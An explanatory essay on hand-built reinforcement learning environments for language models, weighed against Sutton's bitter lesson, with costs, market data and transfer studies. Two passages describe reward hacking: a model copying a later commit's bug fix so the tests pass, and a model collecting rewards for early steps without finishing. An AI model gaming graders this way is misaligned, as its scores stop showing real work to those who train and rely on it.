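# Hand-built reinforcement learning environments and the bitter lesson

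## What the bitter lesson says and what an RL environment is

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated setting in which an AI model attempts tasks and receives scores. A training program uses the scores to change the model. AI companies use these environments to teach language models to write software, operate websites and do office work. People design many of them by hand, task by task, and the companies pay heavily for the work.

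In his well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued from the history of AI that methods which build in human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that scale with computation. Some critics think building RL environments by hand repeats the mistake he described, and they expect better general methods to make the environments unnecessary. Others think the lesson was never about environments. The two sides often disagree about what Sutton's claim covers before they disagree about any evidence.

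### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the fact that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. A research project is short by comparison, so researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed. With fixed computation, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, so researchers add it. It helps at first, and they enjoy seeing their own understanding at work, but the gains later level off. The added knowledge also complicates the program, which makes it harder to exploit the computation that has meanwhile become cheap. The breakthrough then comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead.

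Search means examining many possible continuations before choosing one. Learning means adjusting a program from data or experience. Sutton singles out these two methods because they seem to keep improving as computation increases. He grants that using human knowledge need not conflict with using computation, but thinks it does in practice, because time spent on one leaves less for the other.

He gives four cases as evidence. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. In speech recognition, programs that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on built-in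 human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once designed detectors for edges and other features by hand, but modern neural networks keep only a few general assumptions about images and perform much better.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for finding knowledge: "We want AI agents that can discover like we can". He generalises from a few histories that he picked, and he doesn't estimate how long the process takes.

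### The parts of an environment

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI. Their typical example of an RL environment is a repository, a folder that holds a program's files and the history of changes to them, with failing automated tests. For instance, a calendar program might fail several tests because it mishandles leap years.

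The *environment* is the repository together with the operating system, the tools and the actions open to the model, such as reading files, editing them and running commands. It determines what happens after each action. The *task* is an instruction, here to fix the bug, together with a *grader* that scores the result. This grader checks that the tests that failed before now pass and that the tests that passed before still pass, so the model gains nothing by fixing leap years if it breaks other code. Where no such tests exist, the grader may be another language model that compares the work with a rubric, a written list of criteria.

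One complete attempt is called a *rollout*. For example, the model opens some files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the errors, tries again and stops. A *scaffold*, also called a harness, is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and decides when the model acts.

*Reinforcement learning* connects the scores to the model. In a talk at the conference AI Engineer (2026), Will Brown of the environment company Prime Intellect described the basic quantity as an advantage, the reward of a rollout compared with a baseline:

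A = R − b

If the model attempts the calendar task 64 times and succeeds 16 times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25. With that average as the baseline, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The training program then makes the choices in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all 64 attempts succeed or all 64 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why several people told Barber and Denain that they want at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

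The grader checks only whether the tests pass. A model might look through the repository's later history, find the commit in which a programmer fixed the leap-year bug, and copy the fix. All the tests would pass, though the model would have done no debugging. Getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require is called *reward hacking*.

Definitions of an environment vary. In traditional RL, the environment includes the scoring rule, and a task is one starting position. Brown's company builds its environments from task sets, graders and harnesses, so they include the scaffold as well. It is better to treat the scaffold as separate when judging Sutton's claim, because the scaffold helps solve the task.

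### Knowledge in the solver and knowledge in the problem

The researchers who lost in Sutton's cases had put their knowledge into the solver. They encoded what a good chess position looks like, or how a human throat shapes a vowel. The calendar environment's designer put knowledge into the problem and the scoring but included no advice about debugging, so the model has to find its own way to a solution.

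AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, shows the difference clearly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how it learned, starting from random play. A neural network estimated the likely result from a given position and which moves were promising. A search used those estimates to choose moves in games AlphaZero played against itself, and training then adjusted the network to predict the results of those games and imitate the search's choices. In chess, this took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion engine that judged positions by hand-made criteria, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

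AlphaZero, the best-known success of learning without human knowledge, learned inside a hand-written environment. It used no human games and no human advice about good positions, but it had perfect knowledge of the rules, which people had written down. The program used them to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score the result. In RL terms, the scoring is the grader, and the other two functions belong to the environment.

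*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes DeepMind's next system, MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without receiving the rules. MuZero learned its own model of each game and used it to plan. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that MuZero did without the real game only while planning. It still made its moves in the real game, which had to provide the result of each move and determine the winner.

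The bitter lesson arguably makes environments more important. The forum post *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* assumes, following Sutton, that future models and training algorithms will contain few strong built-in assumptions. If so, what models learn will depend mainly on the environments they train in. A commenter on the post objected that design still matters, since some network architectures learn more than others from the same environment. That seems right, but a better architecture still needs an environment to learn from.

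Scaffolds are more exposed to Sutton's criticism because they give the solver the kind of advice he objected to, such as hand-written procedures for what to remember or when to call a tool. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with Brown and his colleague Johannes Hagemann, predicts that models will learn to manage their own context (the information in front of them at any moment) and that this will replace hand-crafted scaffolds.

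An office simulation is harder to classify than chess, because it could resemble either the rules of chess or the hand-coded features that lost. Suppose it contains a copied email program, a spreadsheet and a customer database, and the task is to file an expense report. This simulation differs from the rules of chess in at least three ways.

A chess simulator can reproduce the whole game because the rules define it completely, but a simulated office leaves out most of what happens in a real one. Its builders decide which parts to reproduce fully and which to fake, based on their view of what matters in the work. If that view is wrong, the model becomes good at the simulation rather than at the real work.

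The scoring is also less certain. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that Sutton's examples all had goals that are easy to measure, whereas most organisations struggle to define theirs. A rubric for office work is partly a theory of what good office work is, and it can end up prescribing how the model should work as well as what it should achieve. A chess program that earned points for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Checking the totals on the expense report is like applying the rules of chess, but awarding points for opening the policy document first is much more like using the old hand-coded features.

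The most serious difference between chess and the calendar task is how much useful training each can supply. Programmers wrote the rules of chess once, and self-play turned them into 44 million games against an opponent that improved as fast as the learner. The calendar task can also produce any number of rollouts, but the model learns nothing more from them once it passes every time. The model then needs a harder task, and if only a person can write it, progress depends on human labour rather than computation. That dependence is a better reason to apply the bitter lesson to environments than the fact that people put knowledge into them.

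### Deep Blue, Stockfish and the long run

Sutton's history is open to dispute. The writer Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, examined roughly 200 million positions per second but judged them with about 8,000 features, many of them drawn from expert knowledge. For example, if the pawn blocking a rook could capture an enemy pawn, the rook received about half the credit it would have had on an open file. This rule proved critical in the second game of the 1997 match. In *Deep Blue*, the machine's builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), list a complex evaluation function among the reasons for its success, alongside the special chips and the parallel search. Deep Blue thus combined expert knowledge with large-scale computation. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to it in 1997.

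Modern Stockfish looks like an even better counterexample. By the late 2010s its main rival was Leela, which learned chess from little more than the rules and a huge number of games. Stockfish's developers then added a small neural network to their fast, conventional search. The network was hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest, according to *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, and the combination beat Leela. Today's Stockfish can run on a phone. The forum post *The 'Bitter Lesson' is Wrong* makes the same point about ordinary software, where programmers rarely use pure quicksort because a different sorting method is better for short lists.

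The usual reply is that Sutton's claim concerns the long run, and Stockfish's later history partly supports this. In version 16.1, the developers removed the last of the hand-made evaluation and relied entirely on neural networks. For version 19, released in September 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. Much of Stockfish's evaluation therefore now comes from Leela, which relies more purely on learning but loses to Stockfish.

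Nearly three decades after Deep Blue, people no longer write the rules for scoring positions in the best chess program, but they still help decide what inputs it uses and how it searches. Stockfish 18 added network inputs that show which pieces are under threat, which the project credits to a large community effort, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Stockfish still wins the main championships.

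Nielsen's second complaint, that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, matters more for environments. A lab that must train a model this year learns little from the lesson. Hand-built environments could be the best thing to buy now and obsolete later without contradicting Sutton's argument. Nielsen also quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, who thinks the lesson applies most where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Office work fits that description far better than chess does, which is some reason to distrust detailed rubrics for it.

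### Three things "swept away" could mean

*Don't Build an RL Environment Startup* advises a lone researcher with spare time to try selling an environment to a lab, but advises anyone who wants a lasting business to stay away. This advice implies a forecast that a business selling environments is unlikely to last. That forecast could come true in several ways, and each would need different evidence.

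Models might write the environments. One model would take a working calendar program, plant a bug, write the tests and give the result to another model for practice. Models would still train in environments, perhaps far more of them, but most of the human labour of building them would no longer be needed. In an early example, *EnvScaler* (2026), a program generates environments full of tools and the checks that score them. Training three models on worked examples from these environments raised their average scores on three tests of tool use by about 4, 9 and 12 points, and RL raised them further.

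Alternatively, training might transfer so well that most environments become unnecessary. A model that had practised on a few hundred software projects could then file expenses without training in a simulated finance department. AlphaZero gives little reason to expect this. It used one algorithm to master three games, but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network which has learned chess cannot play Go well. Language models start with far broader knowledge than AlphaZero had, so the comparison is loose, though one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well than others to new abilities.

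The remaining possibility is *continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning from experience after deployment. It would learn from its mistakes with a company's real expense system, much as a new employee does. The workplace would serve as the environment. The model would still need feedback, such as a colleague's correction or a rejected claim, but nobody would have to build a replica of the office in advance.

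None of these developments requires the others. A model could write thousands of environments and still need to practise in each kind, and a model that learned on the job might still need a simulator for work where a beginner's mistakes would do too much harm.

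## How environments are built, what they cost and who buys them

An environment for office work starts with an invented business. In a talk published by Sequoia Capital as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, divides production into worlds, apps and tasks. Mercor recruits lawyers, bankers and other professionals to train and test AI models, and sells environments to AI labs. Foody has a product to promote, but he describes in unusual detail how his company makes it.

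### The world and its applications

In Foody's legal example, lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins write a scenario based on a project they worked on. They then outline a data room (the shared collection of documents in a legal matter), listing the messages, emails and files it should hold, along with the file sizes. Language models help write the contents.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor used role-play to build its public benchmark. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers took roles such as partner or analyst and spent five to ten days delivering a project, while one expert played the customer. The emails, spreadsheets and slides from each project became a world, with an average of 166 files. The 256 experts who contributed to the 33 worlds and 480 tasks had an average of almost 13 years of professional experience.

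The model needs applications to open these files in, and engineers usually build copies of real ones. Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a project that creates practice environments for models that operate websites, explains that every attempt in a live bank or email account would change that account, with no way to reset it. Training repeats a task thousands of times and needs the same starting point each time.

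The price of a copied website or app depends on how faithful the copy is. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that environment companies hire overseas developers to imitate sites such as DoorDash and charge about $20,000 per site, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One person told Barber and Denain that a good copy of a complex product like Slack costs around $300,000. A lab researcher complained to them that many sellers use a model to write websites that are buggy and useless for training.

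Coding environments need less invention because real projects supply both the setting and the problems. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks taken from GitHub. Its makers started with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. They kept a change only if it came with tests, at least one test failed without it, and all the failing tests passed with it. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original pull requests. Kourabi and Patel believe private code is now valuable enough for buyers to acquire defunct startups just to get it.

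### The task, the grader and reward hacking

In one task in Foody's data room, the model has to compare the maximum liabilities of a tanker company and an energy company under a petroleum law. The answer depends on details scattered through the files. A lawyer writes the question and then a rubric for marking the answers.

Vidgen and colleagues required each line of a rubric to be a short statement that a reader could mark true or false. Tasks had about four such lines on average, and a model that missed any of them failed the task. The experts also wrote a correct answer and marked it against the rubric to check that the two agreed. For a fifth of the tasks, other experts who had not seen the task before did the work from scratch. They found a minor fault in about one task in ten.

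Another language model did the grading. When Vidgen and colleagues compared its grades with human ones, it had wrongly passed 7 of the 535 criteria that humans failed and wrongly failed 4 of the 212 that humans passed. That is accurate enough for a benchmark, but training needs a more reliable grader because RL also reinforces any behaviour that scores well by fooling the grader.

People in the industry told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the quality they cared about most, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking. Mercor scores ten attempts by the model that the customer wants to improve, then has people and AI reviewers judge whether the scores are fair. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure at Surge AI, which also sells environments. Surge had tried scoring parts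 of an attempt separately, but the model learned to collect rewards for the early parts instead of finishing the job, so the company switched to one score for the whole attempt.

### Why the difficulty must fit the model

A sound task can still be useless for training if the model always passes or always fails it, as the calendar example showed. The widely used group-based form of RL refines that example's calculation by dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary within a group of attempts. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, give the formula for the advantage of one attempt:

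A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With the calendar example's 16 successes in 64 attempts, each success now has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9 and each failure's is about −0.13. A rare success therefore changes the model strongly, which helps if the model has found a solution and does harm if it has found a loophole.

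The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^64, where p is the model's pass rate. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance is about 73%. At 0.1% it is about 6%, so a lab would have to run about 16 groups of 64, or roughly a thousand attempts, to expect one group the model can learn from. This fits the minimum pass rate of 2% or 3% that several people gave Barber and Denain. Foody looks for tasks that a model fails on a single try but solves once or twice in 16. A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, so the builder needs another expert to solve it blind.

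Partial credit makes harder tasks usable. Surge's starting model fully solved only about 17% of the tasks in at least one of four attempts. Mehta and colleagues therefore gave credit for each criterion an attempt met. If it met fewer than half, they added a small reward for effort, such as making several tool calls. With these changes, 83% of the tasks produced some reward. However, rewarding tool calls steers the model toward a particular way of working, which is the kind of guidance Sutton warned against.

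Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. By the formula, a model can still learn from a task it passes 70% of the time, so a lab that drops the task at that point is choosing to use its computation on harder ones. The copied applications last longer, because labs buy a website once and reuse it for later models. A single application can support hundreds of tasks. People mostly have to renew the tasks and graders.

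### What a task is worth

Labs will discard the environments they buy, but Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025) that labs were about to pay much more for them. All three work at Mechanize, which builds and sells environments.

They started from the computation that each task consumes. An attempt at a difficult task then used about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Attempts were growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. They priced these at $15 per million, the rate xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model, and assumed 64 attempts per task:

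500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

A lab would use the task about five times, in experiments and full training runs, which brings the total computing cost to $2,400. Erdil and colleagues concluded that a lab would be foolish to spend that much on computation for a $100 task, and predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

The arithmetic is right, but two of the assumptions are doubtful. The $15 is a retail price. Erdil and colleagues defend it by arguing that a lab could sell the same computation to customers, which is true only if the lab has customers for all of it. The result also depends heavily on that price. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who doesn't sell environments, guessed that a long attempt costs between 10 cents and $1, whereas Mechanize's figures imply $7.50. He estimated that the computation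 for a hard coding task costs $10 to $1,000, but agreed that a lab could reasonably spend a similar amount on the environment.

The other doubtful assumption is that spending on tasks and spending on computation should rise in proportion. Expensive computation justifies an expensive task only if the extra money makes the task better. Extra money may improve a legal problem that needs a specialist much more than it improves a spreadsheet exercise.

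Judging by later prices, Mechanize's forecast was about right for difficult professional work but probably too high for the average task. In early 2026, people in the industry told Barber and Denain that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and that $20,000 was possible but rare. By the middle of the year, Foody gave $2,000 as the price of a legal task and $50 to $10,000 as Mercor's full range. He gave the example of a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, which comes to $1,500 before Mercor's margin. Most of this evidence comes from sellers, including many of the people Barber and Denain interviewed, and sellers have reason to quote high prices.

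Greenblatt also calculated that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. He thought a large lab could plausibly spend that much, since it would be about a twentieth of the biggest AI companies' annual spending at the time. Barber and Denain made a similar comparison with OpenAI's computation for research and development, which they expected to cost around $19 billion in 2026.

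### The buyers and the market

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. ForkLog, a news site, put OpenAI's planned spending on experts and environments at about $1 billion for 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. Both companies' figures are for planned spending, and OpenAI's include other work by experts.

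By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Almost all were young firms with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Kourabi and Patel believed that Anthropic was buying from more than a dozen suppliers, probably to push prices down through competition. OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall, and was building its own team to avoid paying the suppliers' margins. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a lab pays four or five times as much to keep an environment from its rivals.

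Three hundred copied websites at $20,000 each would cost $6 million, so most of a billion-dollar budget must go to other things, presumably tasks and the experts who write them. That favours companies that can recruit experts quickly. Surge, which had $1.2 billion of revenue in 2024 according to Dataconomy, had set up a unit for environments by September 2025.

Mercor's finances are the best public evidence of what happened next. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. Gross revenue includes what Mercor pays its contracted experts, which is about two-thirds of the total according to 茄子 (2026),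 *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting.

In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications. On November 10 Mercor announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Part of the money went to employees who sold shares, but Mercor hasn't said how much. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) promised to spend some of the rest on more environments. Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. Nvidia, one of the investors, is also a customer, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*.

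Foody said in the Sequoia Capital talk that certain labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month, but orders that large can't be typical at $2,000 a task. One such order would cost $100 million, and Mercor's entire revenue averaged about $102 million a month in the first half of the year. Foody also said that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter. If a task takes ten hours, that is enough for about 83,000 tasks a month across all customers. A lab may have bought 50,000 tasks in an exceptional month, or bought much cheaper ones.

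Mercor also sells tests of models, ready-made datasets and experts' time by the hour, so only part of its revenue comes from environments. Its growth shows that labs are buying much more expert work than a year ago, but the size of the environment market remains uncertain.

### Whether the training transfers

A lab needs fewer environments if what a model learns in one helps it in others. Foody reported that Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computation, and that the model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. He said it also improved on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, and on an older Mercor test that has no data rooms. However, the law tasks closely resembled the training tasks, and he described the other gains only in general terms.

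The run also used about $280 of computation per task, far less than the tasks would cost at $2,000 each. At that price, all 1,800 would cost $3.6 million. The gap would be smaller if a lab reused the tasks several times, as Mechanize assumed.

Surge's experiment is better documented. Mehta and colleagues trained an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers, but no software development. The model improved by 2.8 to 9.6 percentage points on five outside tests, two of which covered software work. On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks models to fix problems in real programs, its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model also ran a formal test of its code in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, so it may have learned a general habit of checking its work.

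Mehta and colleagues did only one training run, and the largest gain came on a test that had inspired the training tasks and shared some of their tools. Before RL began, the model had also been trained to imitate 3,000 good attempts by a stronger model, so RL may not account for all of the improvement.

Researchers who don't sell environments have found weaker transfer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in one of five text environments at a time and tested them in the other four. Training in a simulated household raised the larger model's score on household tasks from 27% to 92%, but the average gain in unfamiliar environments was only about 3.4 points. Training it to answer questions with a search engine raised its score in an online shop from 29% to 47%, since both tasks require good searches. Training in a simple grid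 world cut the shop score to 10%, because the grid world lists the permitted actions at every step and the model had come to rely on the list.

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, often found that training in one environment lowered a model's scores in others. In one run, training in the simulated household raised a model's score there by 47 points but lowered its score in the online shop from 34% to 15%. Realism didn't explain which environments transferred best. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved other abilities better than training in the household did. With irrelevant details added to the household, such as the colour of a wall, the shop score fell only to 24%. These results are a problem for companies that charge for realism, though a few simple games are weak evidence about how well training in a copy of Slack would transfer.

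Microsoft researchers tested a kind of realism closer to what labs buy. They compared shallow practice worlds, which had short, self-contained tasks, with deep ones, in which early actions changed what was possible later. On the live website of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, training in the shallow world left a model's score at 48%, while training in the deep one raised it to 65%. Reproducing the consequences of actions may therefore matter more than reproducing a site's appearance. The models learned by imitating successful attempts rather than through RL, so the result may not carry over exactly to RL training.

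The studies by Xi and Liu probably understate what a large lab achieves, because they used small models and mostly trained in one environment at a time. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports strong transfer from mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text models are first trained on, and little transfer from rarer subjects. Much office work happens in private systems and rarely appears in public text, so training on it may also transfer little.

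When Microsoft's researchers raised the number of practice attempts in the same worlds from 6,400 to 20,000, scores on one set of live websites barely changed and scores on another fell. Adding new kinds of world continued to help. These results suggest that a lab has more reason to pay for tasks from another profession than for another thousand legal tasks if it wants its model to handle unfamiliar work.

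## The argument that hand-building shows a missing ability to learn

Labs would need far fewer environments if their models could pick up a new job the way people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) used this point to argue about how far away human-level AI is. (He is not the Patel who wrote with Kourabi about the environment market.) He was arguing against people who believe both that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a few years off and that labs are right to spend heavily on RL for language models. By AGI he means, roughly, AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

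### Patel's dilemma

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Either models will soon learn on the job, directing their own learning, or they won't.
2. If they will, teaching them skills in advance, one by one, is pointless.
3. If they won't, AGI is not near.
4. So either the environments are pointless or AGI is not near.

Patel thinks the labs' behaviour shows that they expect models to go on generalising badly and learning little on the job. The labs pay suppliers to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, though people never have to rehearse every program they might one day use.

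Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a lab could easily train a model to do it. Patel objected that the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that next week she will have a different small task. He argued that nobody will build a training program for each task, and that human workers are valuable because they can learn such things from a few remarks and some practice.

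Patel drew partly on Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argued that better data explains a large share of the gains that people credit to better algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributed this mainly to training data that matches the tasks people test. He compared labs' spending on experts and environments to earlier work on expert systems, programs that stored specialists' rules. Labs now pay specialists for worked examples and train models to imitate those examples. Millidge took the effort this requires as a sign that models lack the core learning ability that an AGI must have. It moved his forecast only "slightly" later, and he admitted that he was offering experience rather than detailed evidence.

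The comparison with expert systems fits worked examples better than environments. An expert system's rules told the program how to reach a conclusion, whereas the tests in the calendar example only check the repaired program. Millidge's point about labour applies to both, because somebody still has to write the next task.

### Skills that many customers share

One reply to Patel is that teaching a skill once, during training, is cheaper than having every copy of a model relearn it for every customer. Suppose an environment costs C to build, N customers need the skill, and learning it on the job costs c per customer. Building the environment is cheaper when

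C < N × c

If a model could learn Slack on the job at a cost of $5 per customer in computation and mistakes, building a $300,000 copy of Slack to train it in advance would still be worthwhile for more than 60,000 customers. Only one customer needs the model to learn the biologist's slides, so the cost of training for them in advance couldn't be shared.

Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals. He even expects sharing knowledge between copies to be one of AGI's great advantages. But he argues that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company, which models have no reliable way to acquire.

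That seems right, but conceding it weakens his inference from the spending. Labs mostly buy copies of popular websites and office programs, and tasks in fields like law and finance. These teach skills that many customers need, so a lab might still buy them even if its models learned well on the job. Evidence for a missing ability has to come from work like the biologist's, for which nobody builds an environment.

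### Training an AI researcher first

People who expect AGI within five years gave Patel another answer. They said the environments only have to produce a superhuman AI researcher. A lab could then run a million copies of it, which would discover how to learn efficiently from experience.

In December 2025 Patel called this "super implausible". Humans have looked for such a method for most of a century, and he didn't believe that a system without a child's ability to learn would find it. He compared the plan to the joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. But people have often built machines that do what they can't do themselves, so a researcher might discover a learning method without being able to learn that way. Patel's objection holds only if AI research requires a lot of the missing kind of learning.

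He also noted that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides. Labs teach models to do this anyway, which he took as a sign that they don't expect general learning to arrive soon. A simpler explanation is that consultants will pay for a model that makes slides.

### Spending that pays back quickly

An environment can be worth buying even if it will soon be obsolete. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab spends $1 billion on environments for its next model. The model's better office work brings in an extra $4 billion a year, and the lab keeps half of that after running costs, so it recovers the $1 billion in six months. Models that learn on the job would make the purchase a mistake only if they arrived within those six months. Even if the lab put the chance of that at 30% and assumed the environments would then be worthless, it would break even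 on average if they otherwise earned about 1.43 times their cost, since 0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1.

On this reasoning, a lab's spending on environments shows what it expects over the next several months and very little about what it expects over the next five years. The reasoning doesn't show that models can learn on the job, only that a lab could buy environments while believing they soon will. Longer-term plans are harder to explain this way. OpenAI reportedly intended to spend about $8 billion by 2030 on experts and environments, which suggests that it expected to need human teachers for some time, though it can always drop the plan.

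### Practice before experience

By June 2026 Patel was describing a more useful role for environments. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the labs' bet that a model trained on millions of tasks in thousands of environments will acquire general problem-solving habits, and will then learn whatever else it needs within a session. Optimists grant that a model needs about a million times as much practice as a person, but they answer that a lab pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

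On this view a model might never have to change its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. It could simply keep six months of a new employee's experience in its context. Patel doubts that this is practical. Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes. Training compresses far more:

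70 billion weights × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

He thinks the compression helps people and models to generalise, because it forces them to keep the useful lessons and lose the transcript.

Patel also doubts that labs can build environments for everything. A model can attempt a coding task a thousand times in identical copies of a repository, but it can't found a thousand companies or run the same election campaign repeatedly, and a single attempt may take years to produce a result. For work like that, a model has to learn from scarce experience that nobody can replay.

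His proposed solution uses both kinds of learning. Training in environments produces an agent that can orient itself in an unfamiliar job. The agent then works with a user for a week, and if the user approves of the result, the lab trains the underlying model on what the agent learned. In one method, on-policy self-distillation, the model with the week's experience in its context acts as the teacher, and the lab trains the same model without that context to make similar predictions. This method needs no separate grader, but the model must have learned the right things during the week.

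If models come to learn on the job this way, the second premise of Patel's dilemma is false. Training in environments would make an agent capable enough to employ, and it would then learn at work. How much of this training it needs depends on how well skills transfer between environments, and the experiments with small models found little transfer between dissimilar ones.

### Sutton and the big world

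Patel treats the language model as a reasonable place to start, but Sutton disagrees. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton said that language models are in some ways a classic case of the bitter lesson, since they improve with massive computation. But he said they are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and that the supply of this knowledge is limited to what is on the internet. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach based on human knowledge losing out.

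Patel asked why a lab couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle. In practice, he said, people who start with human knowledge get locked into it and lose to those with more scalable methods, though he was speculating about why. He also called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that doesn't have to hold for the next 70. The lesson is therefore a reason to doubt hand-built environments, but it doesn't prove that they will fail.

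Sutton's main complaint about language models is that they have no goal, so in ordinary use they get no signal about whether an answer was right. RL environments partly answer this complaint, because a grader supplies a goal. When Patel brought up models that win medals in mathematics, Sutton replied that mathematics means working out the consequences of given assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. Repairing the calendar program is close to mathematics in this respect, but the builders of a simulated office have to guess how customers and colleagues would react.

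This argument draws on the *big world hypothesis*, which Sutton developed with his former student Khurram Javed. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one as its circumstances change. The paper formalizes the idea by treating the agent as part of its environment, which must then have more capacity than the agent. Sutton told Patel that this is why people become useful at work only after they arrive, because nobody could have taught them in advance about the particular clients and habits they would meet.

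The hypothesis is hard to deny, since any agent shares the world with many others as complex as itself. But even if it is true, a given job may involve only a small part of the world. Filing expenses, for example, may vary so little between companies that a small simulation covers most of it. Even researchers who accept the hypothesis want simulators. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the synthetic environments used to test continual learning for changing in unnatural ways, and sets out two criteria for designing better ones.

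### The engineers' holiday

Sutton and Javed applied the hypothesis to the labs' current methods in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). The interviewer, Sonya Huang, asked whether synthetic data, which programs and models generate, counts as a general method that uses computation. Sutton called it "a big mistake". He said that a program that generates data creates a small world and leaves out things that matter, such as the wear in a robot's motors or what other people are thinking.

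Javed objected that a person still has to decide which data is good, since anyone can write a program that produces endless bad data. Huang suggested judging the data by how much it measurably improved the model. Javed responded by asking who would generate the data if all the engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the other big labs went on holiday. To build a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, he argued, a lab would first have to hire people who understood the problem.

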